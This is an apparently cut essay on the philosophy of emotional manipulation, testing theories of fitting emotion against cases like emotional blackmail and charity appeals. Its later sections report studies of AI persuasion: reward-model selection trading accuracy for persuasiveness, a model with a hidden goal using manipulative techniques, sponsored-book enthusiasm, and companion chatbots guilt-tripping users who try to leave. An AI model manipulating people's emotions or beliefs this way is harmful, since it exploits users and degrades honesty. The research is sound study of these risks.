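Neblo (2020) quotes the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that resentment points to standards beyond the person who feels it. A resident who resents the ministry implies that the ministry broke a rule that others should accept too, so it is fair to ask what the rule is. Fear is similar, since others can usually ask a frightened person what might happen and how likely it is.

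The advantage of this proposal is that nobody has to read the speaker's mind. It also exposes appeals that work only while their grounds stay vague. If a leaflet showed a crowd of young men above the words "Are you safe?", its author would have to say what danger the men pose, and might not be able to.

But a dishonest speaker can state a ground for an emotion. Noggle's politician could openly claim that immigrants are criminals and hide the real reason for wanting fewer of them. Stating a ground also doesn't keep the emotion in proportion, just as people often fear a side effect too much even when its odds are printed.

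The requirement could also silence people who can't yet explain their anger. Lorde wrote that anger can help women see their oppression more clearly, which suggests the feeling may come before the explanation. It would be harsh to tell a worker who feels humiliated by a manager to keep quiet until she can name the rule he broke. It is more reasonable to expect professional persuaders to have an explanation ready and to give everyone else time to find one.

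Stating the ground is probably the most useful of the three proposals for public debate, because listeners can apply it even when they don't trust the speaker. But it works better as a rule for arguing fairly than as a definition of manipulation, because someone can refuse to explain outrage that they sincerely and correctly think fits.

### How outraged other people seem

People who aren't sure how angry to be may look at how angry everyone else is, and research on social media suggests that this can mislead them. In *How Social Learning Amplifies Moral Outrage Expression in Online Social Networks* (2021), William Brady and colleagues analysed 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users and reported two experiments with 240 participants in total. People who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage were more likely to express it again. They also adapted to how much outrage was usual in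 their network. Likes and shares made less difference in ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was common.

These results concern what people express. Someone who posts angrier messages after getting likes may have become angrier, may have gained the confidence to say what they already felt, or may want more likes.

For a 2023 paper, *Overperception of Moral Outrage in Online Social Networks Inflates Beliefs about Intergroup Hostility*, Brady and another group of colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had felt when they wrote their messages, then asked other people to judge the writers' outrage from the messages alone. The observers systematically overestimated it, and those who spent more time learning about politics on social media overestimated it more. In further experiments, overestimating individuals' outrage led people to overestimate the outrage of whole groups and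 to think that hostile communication was more normal than it was.

This does not necessarily conflict with the finding that people doubt others' expressed emotions. Andrews and colleagues compared emotional messages with neutral ones, whereas the 2023 study compared observers' judgements with the writers' own reports. The news account of the newer experiments also mentions fear and sadness, not outrage. People might easily overestimate one stranger's anger and still suspect another of exaggerating their sadness.

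A persuader can exploit the overestimate. Suppose a resident feels anger of 4 about the hotel, and Helen thinks 4 is right. If she reads out the twenty angriest posts she can find and says the whole town feels this way, the resident may decide that 4 is too mild and work up to 7. If Helen wants this to happen, she is manipulating the resident by giving a false impression of the neighbours.

But the studies can't show how much outrage the hotel merits. Getting likes is the wrong kind of reason to be angry, but anger that gets likes may still be fitting. Knowing how angry people really are doesn't settle the question either, because the majority can be too angry or not angry enough. If most white Americans in 1965 felt only mild annoyance about segregation, that was not evidence that Baldwin was too angry.

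## Manipulation with fitting emotions, and unfitting emotions without manipulation

Helen and David could agree about which emotions the hotel merits and still disagree about who was manipulating the town. Philosophers have offered counterexamples to both parts of the fittingness test: that manipulating people through emotion requires aiming at an unfitting emotion, and that aiming at one is always manipulative.

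### Provoking anger that fits

Klenk challenges the first claim with the case of a politician who thinks voters are irrational. The politician makes sexist remarks to enrage his opponents. They protest loudly, as he hoped, and the protests dismay his base and undecided voters, which helps his campaign. Anger is a reasonable response to sexist remarks, so the emotion he arouses is fitting, but he still seems to be manipulating his opponents.

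Provoking people in order to exploit their reaction looks like one way of manipulating them, so a defender of the test probably can't answer that the politician is only provoking his opponents. A more promising reply is that he is trying to give the undecided voters an unfitting emotion, if he knows that the protest is justified and wants them to be alarmed by it. But this shows only that he manipulates the voters, and Klenk's case is about the opponents.

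Perhaps the opponents' anger misdirects their attention. A loud protest will help him, which matters a great deal to how they should respond. If he is relying on their anger to keep them from thinking of this, he fails the extended test, which also covers salience. This is probably what happens in most real cases of political baiting. But he might expect them to see that protesting will help him and to protest anyway, because they think sexism must always be answered. Their attention would then not be misdirected. He would be exploiting their principles, but it is less clear whether he would be manipulating them.

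He might also be relying on a false belief, for instance that his remarks were a sincere outburst. Klenk considers a similar reply about another politician, who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about it. A defender could say that her voters break a norm against acting on insincere influence. Klenk answers that this comes close to defining manipulation as getting people to break a norm against being manipulated. That is a good objection to the norm, but it doesn't rule out that the first politician is relying on an ordinary false belief. Whether a remark is bait is plainly relevant to whether one should respond to it.

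In a less political example from Cohen, a beggar watches a family until they enter an expensive chocolate shop, then asks the father for money. In the street, the father would have walked on. In the shop he has time, his hand is already in his pocket, and he wants to set his children an example. He gives, acting on his own values. Cohen thinks the beggar has manipulated him without making any of his mental states faulty. A defender could reply that the beggar has only chosen a moment when the father can see clearly how much luxury he can afford and how little the beggar has. If that contrast moves the father, it seems fair to call this skilful fundraising.

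Cohen also argues that someone can "rub it in" manipulatively even when guilt is merited, because societies have norms about who may rebuke whom, over what and in what words. But rubbing it in usually makes guilt stronger than it should be, which already counts as manipulative under the test. If the guilt stays at the right strength, the rebuke may be rude rather than manipulative.

### A threat that makes the fear fit

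Klenk's other important case is emotional blackmail. Mark is a terrible cook who doesn't take rejection lightly. At lunch he tells his wife, Carola, "Eat the food I cooked for you or I will hurt myself." If he is bluffing, his threat is clearly manipulative by the test, because he is trying to make her afraid of something he knows won't happen. But suppose he means it. Then he really will be in danger if she refuses, so her fear for him fits. It fits even though he created the danger himself, just as a fire merits the same fear whether lightning or an arsonist started it.

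One reply is that Mark is coercing Carola, since coercion works by threats. That is plausible for such a serious threat, even though he is threatening himself, but not for milder emotional blackmail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "emotional blackmail" for making it clear that one will sulk or withdraw one's friendship, and few people would call that coercion. If Mark says only that he will sulk all weekend, Carola's dread of the weekend may still be fitting.

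A defender also cannot distinguish coercion from manipulation simply by saying that coercion applies stronger pressure. Cohen compares a gang member who threatens to beat you up unless you hand over your shoes with a rich man who, for his own amusement, offers you a million dollars for them. The offer may be much harder to resist, but people normally call the threat coercive and the offer manipulative.

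A second reply is that the fault lies in another of Carola's mental states. Mark may want her to feel guilty at the thought of refusing, as if his injury would be her fault. That guilt would be unfitting, and many blackmailers probably rely on it. But Carola may know that she wouldn't be to blame, and eat the lunch simply because she loves him. Klenk also objects to this strategy in general. A defender who searches hard enough will find some violated norm in every case of manipulation, but if the norms are of very different kinds, saying that manipulators aim to violate one explains little.

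Some philosophers instead accept two kinds of manipulation, trickery and pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that this leaves it unclear why both count as manipulation.

### Pressure as a way of causing mistakes

On Noggle's Mistake Account, all manipulation works by getting the target to make a mistake. The mistake is a faulty mental state when the persuader uses trickery, and akrasia, or acting against one's own judgement, when the persuader uses pressure.

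As Cohen explains the reasoning, someone who wants a reluctant person to do something can change that person's incentives in three ways:

1. They can make doing it so rewarding that it becomes the target's best option.
2. They can make refusing so costly that giving in becomes the target's least bad option.
3. They can add a reward or cost that is too small to change which option is best, and rely on the target to overreact to it.

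In the first two cases, giving in is rational for the target. Only the third is manipulative pressure. The table applies this to Carola's lunch, with invented numbers for how good or bad she thinks each option would be.

| What Mark does | Eating | Refusing | What it means if she eats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers to do her chores for a week | 2 | 0 | She has accepted a good bargain |
| Threatens to sulk | -4 | -2 | She has acted akratically, so this is manipulation |
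| Threatens to hurt himself | -4 | -50 | She has made no mistake |

According to the bookseller Foyles's description of Noggle's book, people tend to choose a lesser good over a greater one when the lesser one is available immediately. This may explain why sulking works. Carola can have peace at once by eating, while the benefits of standing up to Mark come later.

For emotional appeals, the Mistake Account differs less from the original test than it seems to. Mason thinks the strength of an emotion includes how far it moves someone to act. If that is right, Carola's dread of a sulk is probably too strong when it makes her act against her own judgement, and Mark's attempt to arouse it could already count as manipulative under the original test. The new account is more useful for cases like nagging, which may wear down a person's resistance without giving them any unfitting emotion.

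Cohen doubts that pressure always works through akrasia. In one of his examples, which comes from Anne Barnhill, a couple disagree over whether to take a family camping trip. During the discussion, one parent asks the children who wants to go, and they cheer. The other parent correctly judges that going is now better than disappointing them, and so gives in to manipulative pressure without making a mistake. Cohen adds that a healthy social life requires some willingness to let other people sway us, so giving in needn't be a mistake even when it isn't strictly the best option.

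Carola is in a similar position if Mark threatens to hurt himself. Suppose she thinks it over and concludes that keeping him safe is worth a bad lunch. Her fear is fitting, and she does what she rightly judges best. Noggle could call this coercion, but that answer wouldn't work for the camping trip.

Noggle could also point to the longer term. If Carola gives in every time, Mark will learn that threats work, so giving in might be a mistake. But she may have considered this and decided to eat today while she looks for professional help for him. Noggle judges persuaders by what they are trying to do, but this doesn't solve the problem, because Mark may expect her to reason in exactly this way. He still seems to be manipulating her, and her sensible response doesn't make his behaviour any better. The Mistake Account therefore handles sulking and nagging fairly well, but not a blackmailer who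 makes giving in the right choice. Some rival theories look at why Mark chose to influence her this way, which seems more promising for that case.

### Unfitting emotions without manipulation

The second claim, that aiming at an unfitting emotion is enough for manipulation, also faces apparent counterexamples. The director of a horror film wants the audience to be afraid, although nothing in the cinema can hurt them. One could say that their fear fits because the monster is dangerous in the story, although that doesn't cover a sudden loud noise meant only to make people jump. Judging fit by the story may explain why some films do seem manipulative. Cohen says that a kitschy film that piles up melodramatic tragedies to extort tears may well be manipulative, because the emotions it produces are faulty. Perhaps its story doesn't merit so many tears.

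Other examples don't involve fiction:

- A coach thinks the team has a 10% chance of winning, but gives a pep talk meant to make the players feel almost certain of victory. Their confidence may improve their chances, but not by that much.
- A woman's project has failed, and a colleague jokes with her until she is more cheerful than he thinks the facts warrant.
- A poker player with a strong hand sighs, hoping that an opponent will feel confident and bet more.
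- A job applicant wears an expensive suit to impress the interviewers, though it gives them little reason to admire the applicant.

Cohen thinks that coaches manipulate athletes to get the best performance out of them, but many players would say they expect exaggeration from a pep talk. Noggle has written that it isn't clear whether dressing well for an interview counts as manipulation.

Fischer and Illies (2018), in *Modulated feelings*, repeat another of Barnhill's objections, which is that giving someone a drug could count as manipulating them on Noggle's 1996 definition. Suppose a man secretly drugs a rival's drink to make him panic. The panic is unfitting and the man intends it, but it is more natural to say that he drugged his rival than that he manipulated him.

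One of Cohen's examples is weaker. A couple on a bad date fill the silence by discussing abstract ideas, and each picks up a few bad beliefs from the other's careless arguments. Cohen rightly says neither manipulates the other. But the bad beliefs are only a side effect, so Noggle's definition doesn't count this as manipulation either.

### Whether consent, benefit or context makes the difference

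Consent seems to explain the horror film and the poker game, since the audience wants a fright and the players have agreed to a game that includes bluffing. It wouldn't cover an actor hired by the cinema to shout that the building was on fire, because nobody agreed to that fear. But consent doesn't explain why comforting the woman whose project failed isn't manipulative, because she never agreed to it. It also doesn't distinguish a kitschy film from a horror film, since both audiences have consented equally.

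Consent might also make manipulation acceptable while leaving it manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia treats stage plays that work on their audience's emotions, and trickery in games and athletic contests, as manipulation that isn't wrong. If that is right, these cases aren't counterexamples, because the claim is only about what counts as manipulation. This reply works well for poker, where people may praise a player for manipulating an opponent, but less well for comfort. Cohen says that someone who gives a colleague a friendly pat on the shoulder isn't a manipulator, even though the pat gives her no reason to feel better.

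The benefit to the listener might explain why comfort and the pep talk don't seem manipulative, but a beneficial appeal can still seem manipulative. Suppose a father tells his son stories about motorcycle accidents that he knows are exaggerated, to make the boy far more afraid than the danger merits. Even if this saves his son's life, he still seems to be manipulating him. As the Stanford Encyclopedia says about nudges, showing that an influence benefits people doesn't settle whether it is wrongfully manipulative.

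Cohen explains these cases by context. He thinks Noggle would have to stop talking about ideal mental states and ask only whether people's mental states meet acceptable norms, which depend on the situation and the relationships involved. This explains the interview suit and probably the pep talk. But some customs are themselves manipulative. If everyone in a family sulks to get their way, sulking is normal in that family but still manipulative.

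It may be more useful to ask whether the persuader wants the emotion to influence a decision. In *Manipulation, salience, and nudges*, Noggle describes manipulation as tricking someone into relying on a faulty mental state when they deliberate. People watching a horror film don't normally use their fear to decide anything, and the woman whose project failed may only need to get through the afternoon. The coach's players have already decided to play. But if he gives the same talk to persuade an injured player to return to the pitch, he is manipulating that player, who will rely on inflated confidence to make a dangerous decision. The poker player is also manipulating, though within the rules.

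This restriction isn't perfect. It still counts the interview suit as manipulation, if only a trivial kind, because the applicant wants the suit to influence the panel's decision. Paul, who makes Peter angry about the cancelled picnic, may want Peter to dislike Mary without having any particular decision in mind. He would then count as a manipulator only if "deliberation" included how people think about one another in general.

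### Theories that don't require a faulty mental state

Some philosophers think these difficulties show that a fault in the target's mental state isn't what makes influence manipulative. Cohen argued in 2025 that manipulation is a cluster concept, with no set of necessary and sufficient conditions. On his view, cases count as manipulation to the extent that they resemble clear examples of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the metaphor of "mechanification" is central to his theory: to see someone as a manipulator is to see them as operating another person like a machine.

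Six features make this metaphor more apt. Two are that the persuader intends to influence someone in this mechanical way and that they get into the target's head. The table applies the other four to cases from this debate, though people could reasonably fill in some cells differently.

| | Sexist politician | Mark's threat | Friendly comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits a psychological vulnerability | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
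| Isn't transparent | Yes | No | Hardly |
| Has effects the target doesn't want | Yes | Yes | No |
| Differs from what people expect in the situation | Somewhat | Yes | No |

Cohen can therefore call Mark and the politician manipulative without having to find anything wrong with the emotions they arouse. He can also call a case borderline, which seems right for the pep talk. But the theory may not help people who disagree. If Helen thinks an appeal looks like operating a machine and David doesn't, a list of features with no fixed weights is unlikely to resolve their disagreement. Cohen accepts that people need some practical understanding of manipulation before they can apply any definition of it.

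His view also makes calling something manipulation a less serious criticism. Cohen argues in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* that there isn't always a moral reason against manipulating people, because no feature that would make it wrong, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that a morally neutral definition leaves out part of what people normally mean by "manipulation", since they often use the word to express disapproval.

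Fischer and Illies do offer a definition, but theirs doesn't mention fit. On their account, a persuader manipulates someone if three conditions are met:

1. The persuader gets the target to do, want or believe something that the persuader wants them to.
2. The persuader doesn't use force or threaten to use it, and the target could have acted otherwise.
3. The persuader changes how emotionally attractive some end is, so that the target feels more or less inclined to pursue it.

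They base this on Thomas Aquinas's view that people pursue things because they are good in themselves, useful or pleasant. Giving reasons can influence people by appealing to what is good in itself, and bargaining by appealing to what is useful, while manipulation appeals to what is pleasant. They would say that a shopkeeper who decorates a shop to make it more inviting is manipulating people, and so is a parent who sweetens porridge to get children to eat it.

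This definition clearly counts Klenk's politician as manipulative, because he makes protesting more emotionally attractive to his opponents. It seems not to count the horror film if the director wants only to frighten the audience and not to change what they do, want or believe. But Mark's threat to hurt himself may fail the second condition, depending on whether a threat of force against oneself counts.

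The definition differs most from Noggle's when an emotion is fitting. In 1990, a weeping young woman called Nayirah told an informal congressional hearing that Iraqi soldiers had taken incubators from a hospital in Kuwait and left babies to die. It later emerged that she was the Kuwaiti ambassador's daughter and had never worked there, and that a public relations firm had staged the appearance. Fischer and Illies say the story was false, but they locate the manipulation in how the video influenced viewers' emotions, not in the lie. If the story had been true and the viewers' horror fully merited, Fischer and Illies would still call the appeal manipulation, whereas Noggle could have called it legitimate as long as it didn't distort viewers' attention.

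By their definition, the speaker who describes starving children to raise money is also a manipulator. They can accept this, because they don't think manipulation is always bad and don't claim to follow ordinary usage exactly. But they would then need another way to distinguish that speaker from Iago. One obvious difference is still that the children's suffering merits sadness, while Desdemona has done nothing to merit Othello's jealousy.

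## Arousing an emotion because it works

A speaker who describes starving children may try to arouse sadness because the children merit it, or only because it brings in money. Suppose two charities send the same accurate letter about Amina, a girl whose village has lost its harvest, and readers feel as much pity as her situation merits. Grace, who writes for the first charity, would scrap the letter if she learned that the village had plenty of food. Victor, who writes for the second, tested appeals to pity, pride and guilt, and chose pity because it raised the most money. He believes that Amina merits the pity, but he would have sent the letter even if he hadn't believed it.

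On Noggle's account, neither Grace nor Victor manipulates anyone, because both try to arouse an emotion they think is fitting. Many people will still feel that Victor is manipulating his donors in a way that Grace isn't. Some theories support this feeling by looking at why a persuader chose a particular means of influence.

### Reasons as levers

The philosopher Claudia Mills wrote in 1995 that a manipulator treats reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Victor does this when he uses Amina's hunger because it moves people, much as he might use a nicer envelope.

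But Mills also wrote that manipulators knowingly offer bad reasons disguised as good ones. Victor doesn't do this, since Amina's hunger is a good reason to pity her and to give. Gorin points out that these two claims can conflict, because someone who cares only about what works will use good reasons whenever they work better than bad ones. To count Victor as a manipulator, Mills would have to give up the requirement that the reasons be bad.

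### Gorin's four conditions

Gorin's own definition, which Cohen quotes, gives up that requirement. It says that a persuader manipulates someone into doing something if and only if the persuader influences them deliberately and without coercion, and meets one of these conditions:

1. The persuader believes that the target lacks sufficient reason to do it.
2. The persuader believes that the target has sufficient reason, but isn't motivated by that reason.
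3. The target's reason does motivate the persuader, but the persuader deliberately leads the target to act in light of some other reason.
4. The persuader exploits means of influence that don't reliably track reasons, such as framing effects or background music.

Gorin's Election case helps show how the conditions differ. A presidential candidate who is very sceptical about God quotes Scripture at public events so that religious conservatives will think he is like them. They use reason in deciding to vote for him, but he still seems to have manipulated them. If he thinks they have no good reason to vote for him, he meets the first condition. If he thinks his tax plan would benefit them but he only wants power, he meets the second. If he is running because the plan would benefit them, but gets their votes by making them think he is a fellow believer, he meets the third.

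Victor meets the second condition, because he thinks donors have good reason to give but that isn't why he asks them. Grace doesn't meet it if Amina's need motivates her, but she may meet the third. Suppose she thinks the best reason to give is that her charity feeds whole villages cheaply, and she writes about Amina only because readers respond to a child. She is then leading donors to give for a reason other than the one she thinks best, though it is also a good reason. Cohen interprets the third condition as concerning ulterior motives. On that reading, Grace meets it if she would never ask for undeserved pity but also hopes for a promotion.

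The fourth condition may apply to both fundraisers. One child's story tends to arouse more feeling than a description of many people in need, so pity may not reliably track reasons. Gorin's definition therefore separates Grace from Victor only if we set aside its last two conditions.

The Election case also doesn't show that Victor is a manipulator, because the candidate creates a false impression of his own faith. Voters' warmth toward him as a fellow believer is therefore unfitting, so Noggle can condemn the candidate too. Another of Gorin's cases is harder for Noggle. Someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months and, to win your trust first, gives you sensible advice and sound arguments. You come to trust them, but they have to leave the country and never tell the lie. Gorin thinks they were manipulating you all along, even though you had good reason to trust them. Noggle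 could reply that the advice was part of an attempt to deceive you. That seems right, but Victor's case is different because he isn't planning to deceive his donors later.

### Not caring whether the method reveals reasons

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, offers a simpler definition. A persuader acts manipulatively if and only if both of these are true:

1. The persuader aims to get the target to do, think or feel something through some method.
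2. The persuader disregards whether the method reveals to the target any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk explains that a method reveals reasons if it helps people recognise those reasons and, because they recognise them, act, think or feel in ways the reasons support. The method needn't be an argument. A letter that makes readers feel how hungry Amina is may help them recognise a reason to give that they would otherwise have missed.

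Victor is manipulative on this view because he would have used the letter even if it had revealed nothing. Klenk compares manipulation to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls bullshitting, which is speaking without caring whether what one says is true. A bullshitter may happen to say something true, just as Victor happens to arouse pity that fits.

Grace could still be manipulative by Klenk's definition. Her willingness to scrap the letter shows that she cares whether the pity is deserved, but the definition is about whether she cares how the letter produces it. If she would be just as happy to arouse the same pity with a chemical in the paper that made readers tearful, Klenk would call her manipulative too. Klenk also considers a cafeteria manager manipulative if the manager puts healthy food where students will notice it and wants them to eat well, but doesn't care whether they see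 why they should. By contrast, a marketer whose poster sets out the real benefits of a medicine can avoid being manipulative without caring about the goals of everyone who walks past it.

*Interpersonal Manipulation* also gives a stricter version of the definition, under which people manipulate if their method wouldn't reveal reasons, even if they care whether it does. This seems too harsh. If Grace's letter were so muddled that readers couldn't tell what had happened to Amina, she would be a bad writer but not a manipulator.

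The simpler version is more plausible, but on Klenk's view, calling Victor a manipulator is a weaker criticism than it sounds. Klenk treats manipulation as morally neutral in itself and suspects it is often permissible, for instance when parents influence young children. To condemn Victor, someone would still have to explain why fundraisers should care about revealing reasons when parents sometimes needn't.

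### When ulterior motives matter

Cohen thinks that ulterior motives matter only in some contexts, and illustrates this with two versions of a story. In the first, Dina asks a man she knows whether she should go to a party. He truthfully tells her that people there could help her career, but he is really hoping she will bring a friend he wants to date. Cohen says that the man isn't manipulating Dina, because she asked for advice and he gave her a good reason. In the second version, Dina is attracted to the man, and he gives her the same advice without being asked. Cohen thinks that this time he is manipulating her.

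If Cohen is right, we can't tell whether Victor is manipulating people just from the fact that he wants their money. His letter arrives uninvited, like the advice in the second version, but everyone knows that charities write letters to raise money. If a donor phoned to ask where help was most needed, and Victor truthfully described Amina's village while thinking about his fundraising target, few people would call that manipulation.

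However, the second version may not show that an ulterior motive can make good advice manipulative. Dina will probably hope that the man is interested in her, and he knows he isn't. If he is relying on that hope, he is exploiting an unfitting emotion, which Noggle's account already covers. If Dina weren't attracted to him, and the only difference were that he spoke first, it would be much less clear that he was manipulating her.

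Cohen also notes that if people always act out of self-interest, as some thinkers have believed, nearly all good advice has an ulterior motive, and calling all of it manipulative would be unhelpful. Even if people are less selfish than that, mixed motives are normal. Grace, for example, draws a salary, likes to be praised, and compares how much her letters raise.

### Whether the persuader would stop if the emotion didn't fit

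A counterfactual test deals with mixed motives better. A persuader fails the test if they would still arouse the emotion even if it didn't fit. Grace can want money as much as Victor does and still pass, as long as she would give up the money rather than ask for undeserved pity.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that both fundraisers think Amina merits pity of 5 to 7 out of 10, and that both try out two drafts of the letter twice a year.

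| Draft | Pity it arouses | Raised in spring | Raised in autumn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amina's story, told plainly | 6 | £24,000 | £24,000 |
| The same story, told melodramatically | 9 | £21,000 | £31,000 |

Grace discards any draft of a fundraising letter that arouses too much pity, then picks the remaining draft that raises the most money. Victor picks the draft that raises the most money, however much pity it arouses. In spring, they both send the plain letter. In autumn, Grace sends it again, but Victor switches to the melodramatic one.

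The test needs some refinement. Victor might refuse to send an undeserved appeal only because a journalist could expose him, so we should ask what he would do if it raised just as much money and nobody found out. The test should also cover only fairly ordinary circumstances. Grace might send a misleading letter if her charity were a day from bankruptcy, but this hardly makes her a manipulator now.

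Someone who passes the test may still be acting manipulatively. In another of Cohen's examples, Michael gives Rachel excellent advice to enrol in a master's programme. He plans to enrol in one too, but Rachel feels compelled to do the opposite of whatever he does, so he speaks in a flat voice to hide his plans. He gives the advice because it is good, and presumably wouldn't give it otherwise, but Cohen thinks he is acting manipulatively. One could reply that he is only preventing an irrational reaction. But the example suggests that a persuader who cares about getting the right result can still use a questionable method. Klenk makes the same point about the cafeteria manager.

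A more serious objection is that the donors receive the same letter in spring either way. They learn the same facts, feel the same pity and give for the same reason, so it is hard to see how only Victor's donors could have been manipulated. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) argues that a state of mind can be manipulated without being faulty. If Desdemona had been unfaithful, Othello's belief would have been true, but he could still have complained about how Iago led him to it. On this view, behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way, and a persuader's negligence can be such an injustice.

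That is plausible for Othello, because Iago schemed against him and planted misleading evidence, but less plausible for Victor's donors. Victor's indifference explains why he chose the letter, but the donors gave because Amina is hungry and they learned that from the letter.

A better reply is that donors also have an interest in the letters they will get later. Victor will send the melodramatic version as soon as it raises more money, and Grace won't. Donors therefore have a good reason to prefer her charity in spring, even though the two letters are identical then.

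But by autumn, Victor is manipulative on Noggle's account as well, because he is deliberately arousing more pity than he thinks Amina merits. The theories differ only on the spring letter, where the comparison with lying supports Noggle's view. Someone who tells the truth today, but would have lied if lying had worked better, isn't lying today. Similarly, Victor in spring is probably best described as disposed to manipulate but not manipulating anyone. If so, the counterfactual test is more useful for deciding which persuaders to trust than for defining manipulation.

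### Systems that select whatever persuades

Trustworthiness is especially important for AI systems, because one system can send millions of messages and nobody can check them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out different kinds of content and keeps whatever makes people more likely to vote for a candidate or buy a product. It might influence people in ways we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. Some philosophers call this manipulation only in a looser sense, because the algorithm has no intentions. Klenk's account can count it as genuine manipulation, because the algorithm selects content regardless of whether it reveals reasons to people.

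One can run the counterfactual test without settling this question, by changing the facts so that an emotion no longer fits and checking whether the system still tries to arouse it.

No large study seems to have done exactly this, but there is good evidence about how accuracy changes when developers select for persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults. Most of them talked, for nine minutes on average, with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after, and the researchers compared their final opinions with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

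One method worked much as Victor does. The researchers trained a "reward model" on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one it rated most persuasive. The table compares this method with other changes the researchers studied.

| Change | Effect on persuasion, in points | Effect on the share of accurate claims, in points |
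|---|---|---|
| Picking replies with the reward model (open-source models) | +2.3 | -2.2 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (open-source models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 on average | -16 for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 | -12.5 |
| Telling a model to make up information | -0.7, not significant | -2.5 |

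The reward model had a smaller effect, about 0.6 points, on models that leading companies had already trained extensively. But it raised the persuasive effect of one small open-source model from about 6 points to about 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o. The researchers also estimated that a system combining the most persuasive settings would shift opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition, and that 29.7% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16.0%.

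The last row of the table helps explain why accuracy fell. Telling a model to make things up produced more false claims but no more persuasion, which suggests that the falsehoods themselves didn't persuade people. Models were more persuasive when they made more claims, and more of those claims were false, perhaps because nothing in the selection penalised errors.

By analogy, a system that selects for donations could start arousing excessive pity even if the excess raised no extra money. If the excess did raise more, as it does with Victor's melodramatic letter in autumn, the selection would favour it.

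The analogy has limits. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinions, not feelings, and their results suggest that selecting for persuasion may lead to less emotion, at least in politics. Telling models to use facts worked best of the eight strategies they tried, and telling them to appeal to people's moral values worked worse than telling them to be as persuasive as they could.

### What recent studies found about emotional appeals

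*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence about emotional appeals, but it doesn't show that the most effective appeals are the most emotional. The study tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The model had a hidden goal of changing their views or decisions about public policy, finance or health. In one condition it was told to use manipulative techniques, and in another it was given only the goal and told not to deceive anyone. The model used manipulative techniques when told to, and talking with it could change people's beliefs and behaviour. But how often it used these techniques didn't consistently predict how well it succeeded, so a system that selects for success wouldn't necessarily use them more.

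*How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (Petrova, Sokol and State, 2026) studied 41 strategies, including emotional ones, in 1,017 conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity. Making people feel guilty was the only strategy significantly associated with a lower donation rate, by about 23 percentage points. This may be because people resort to guilt when the other person is already refusing. But if guilt does put donors off, a system that selects for donations will learn to avoid it. That would protect people from guilt trips, but it would also spare them guilt they ought to feel. Like Victor's pity in spring, the system's avoidance of guilt would have nothing to do with whether the emotion fits.

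Donation appeals by AI can work at least as well as human ones. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed social media posts for cancer charities to 658 people in one experiment and 642 in another, and let them donate a 10-cent bonus. In both experiments, GPT-4.5's posts raised slightly more than people's, even though the human writers in the second had a financial incentive to raise as much as possible. The instructions encouraged emotionally engaging language but told writers to avoid false claims. Grace accepts this kind of constraint, but it covers only what the posts say, so a true post that aroused far too much pity would satisfy it.

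Models also appeal to emotions when nobody has told them to persuade. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of five models in everyday conversations, found that appeals to positive emotions were among the models' six most common persuasive techniques. Such appeals may be harmless encouragement, so their frequency alone is weak evidence of manipulation.

The closest thing to a counterfactual test is a shopping study, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), which compared how models described sponsored and unsponsored books. When instructed to persuade customers, the models used superlatives and emotional language 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books, and dampened enthusiasm for the others by adding caveats and warnings 55 points more often. Without that instruction, these differences almost disappeared.

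Sponsorship doesn't make a book more exciting, so the models' enthusiasm seems to have depended on who was paying rather than on the books' merits. But these models were following instructions, so the result doesn't show that training a model to persuade would have the same effect. It also concerns the models' language, not the customers' feelings. A better test would vary the books' quality as well as who sponsored them, and ask customers how excited they felt before and after reading the books.

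## Guilt, loyalty and attachment toward AI systems

A chatbot can arouse feelings about itself. Suppose Leo lives alone and spends most evenings talking to Juno, a character on a companion app, whose chatbots offer friendship or romance. One night he types that he is going to bed, and Juno answers that she exists only for him and begs him not to go. Leo feels guilty and stays for another half hour. He might also feel loyal and grateful to Juno, and bereaved if the company shut her down. These feelings are fitting under different conditions, so the app might be manipulating him when it arouses one but not another.

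### Saying goodbye to a companion app

Messages like Juno's are fairly common. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how chatbots on six apps reply when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a chatbot before saying goodbye, and two of the researchers classified 200 replies from each app. In five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies (37.4%) used at least one of six tactics that the researchers counted as emotional manipulation, with rates ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health, produced no such replies, so companies can evidently avoid them.

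The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 adults, who chatted for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either an ordinary goodbye or one of the tactics, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

| Tactic | Share of the 374 replies | Average time stayed after the reply | Average messages sent after it |
|---|---|---|---|
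| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Implying that leaving hurts the chatbot | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Pressing the user to answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
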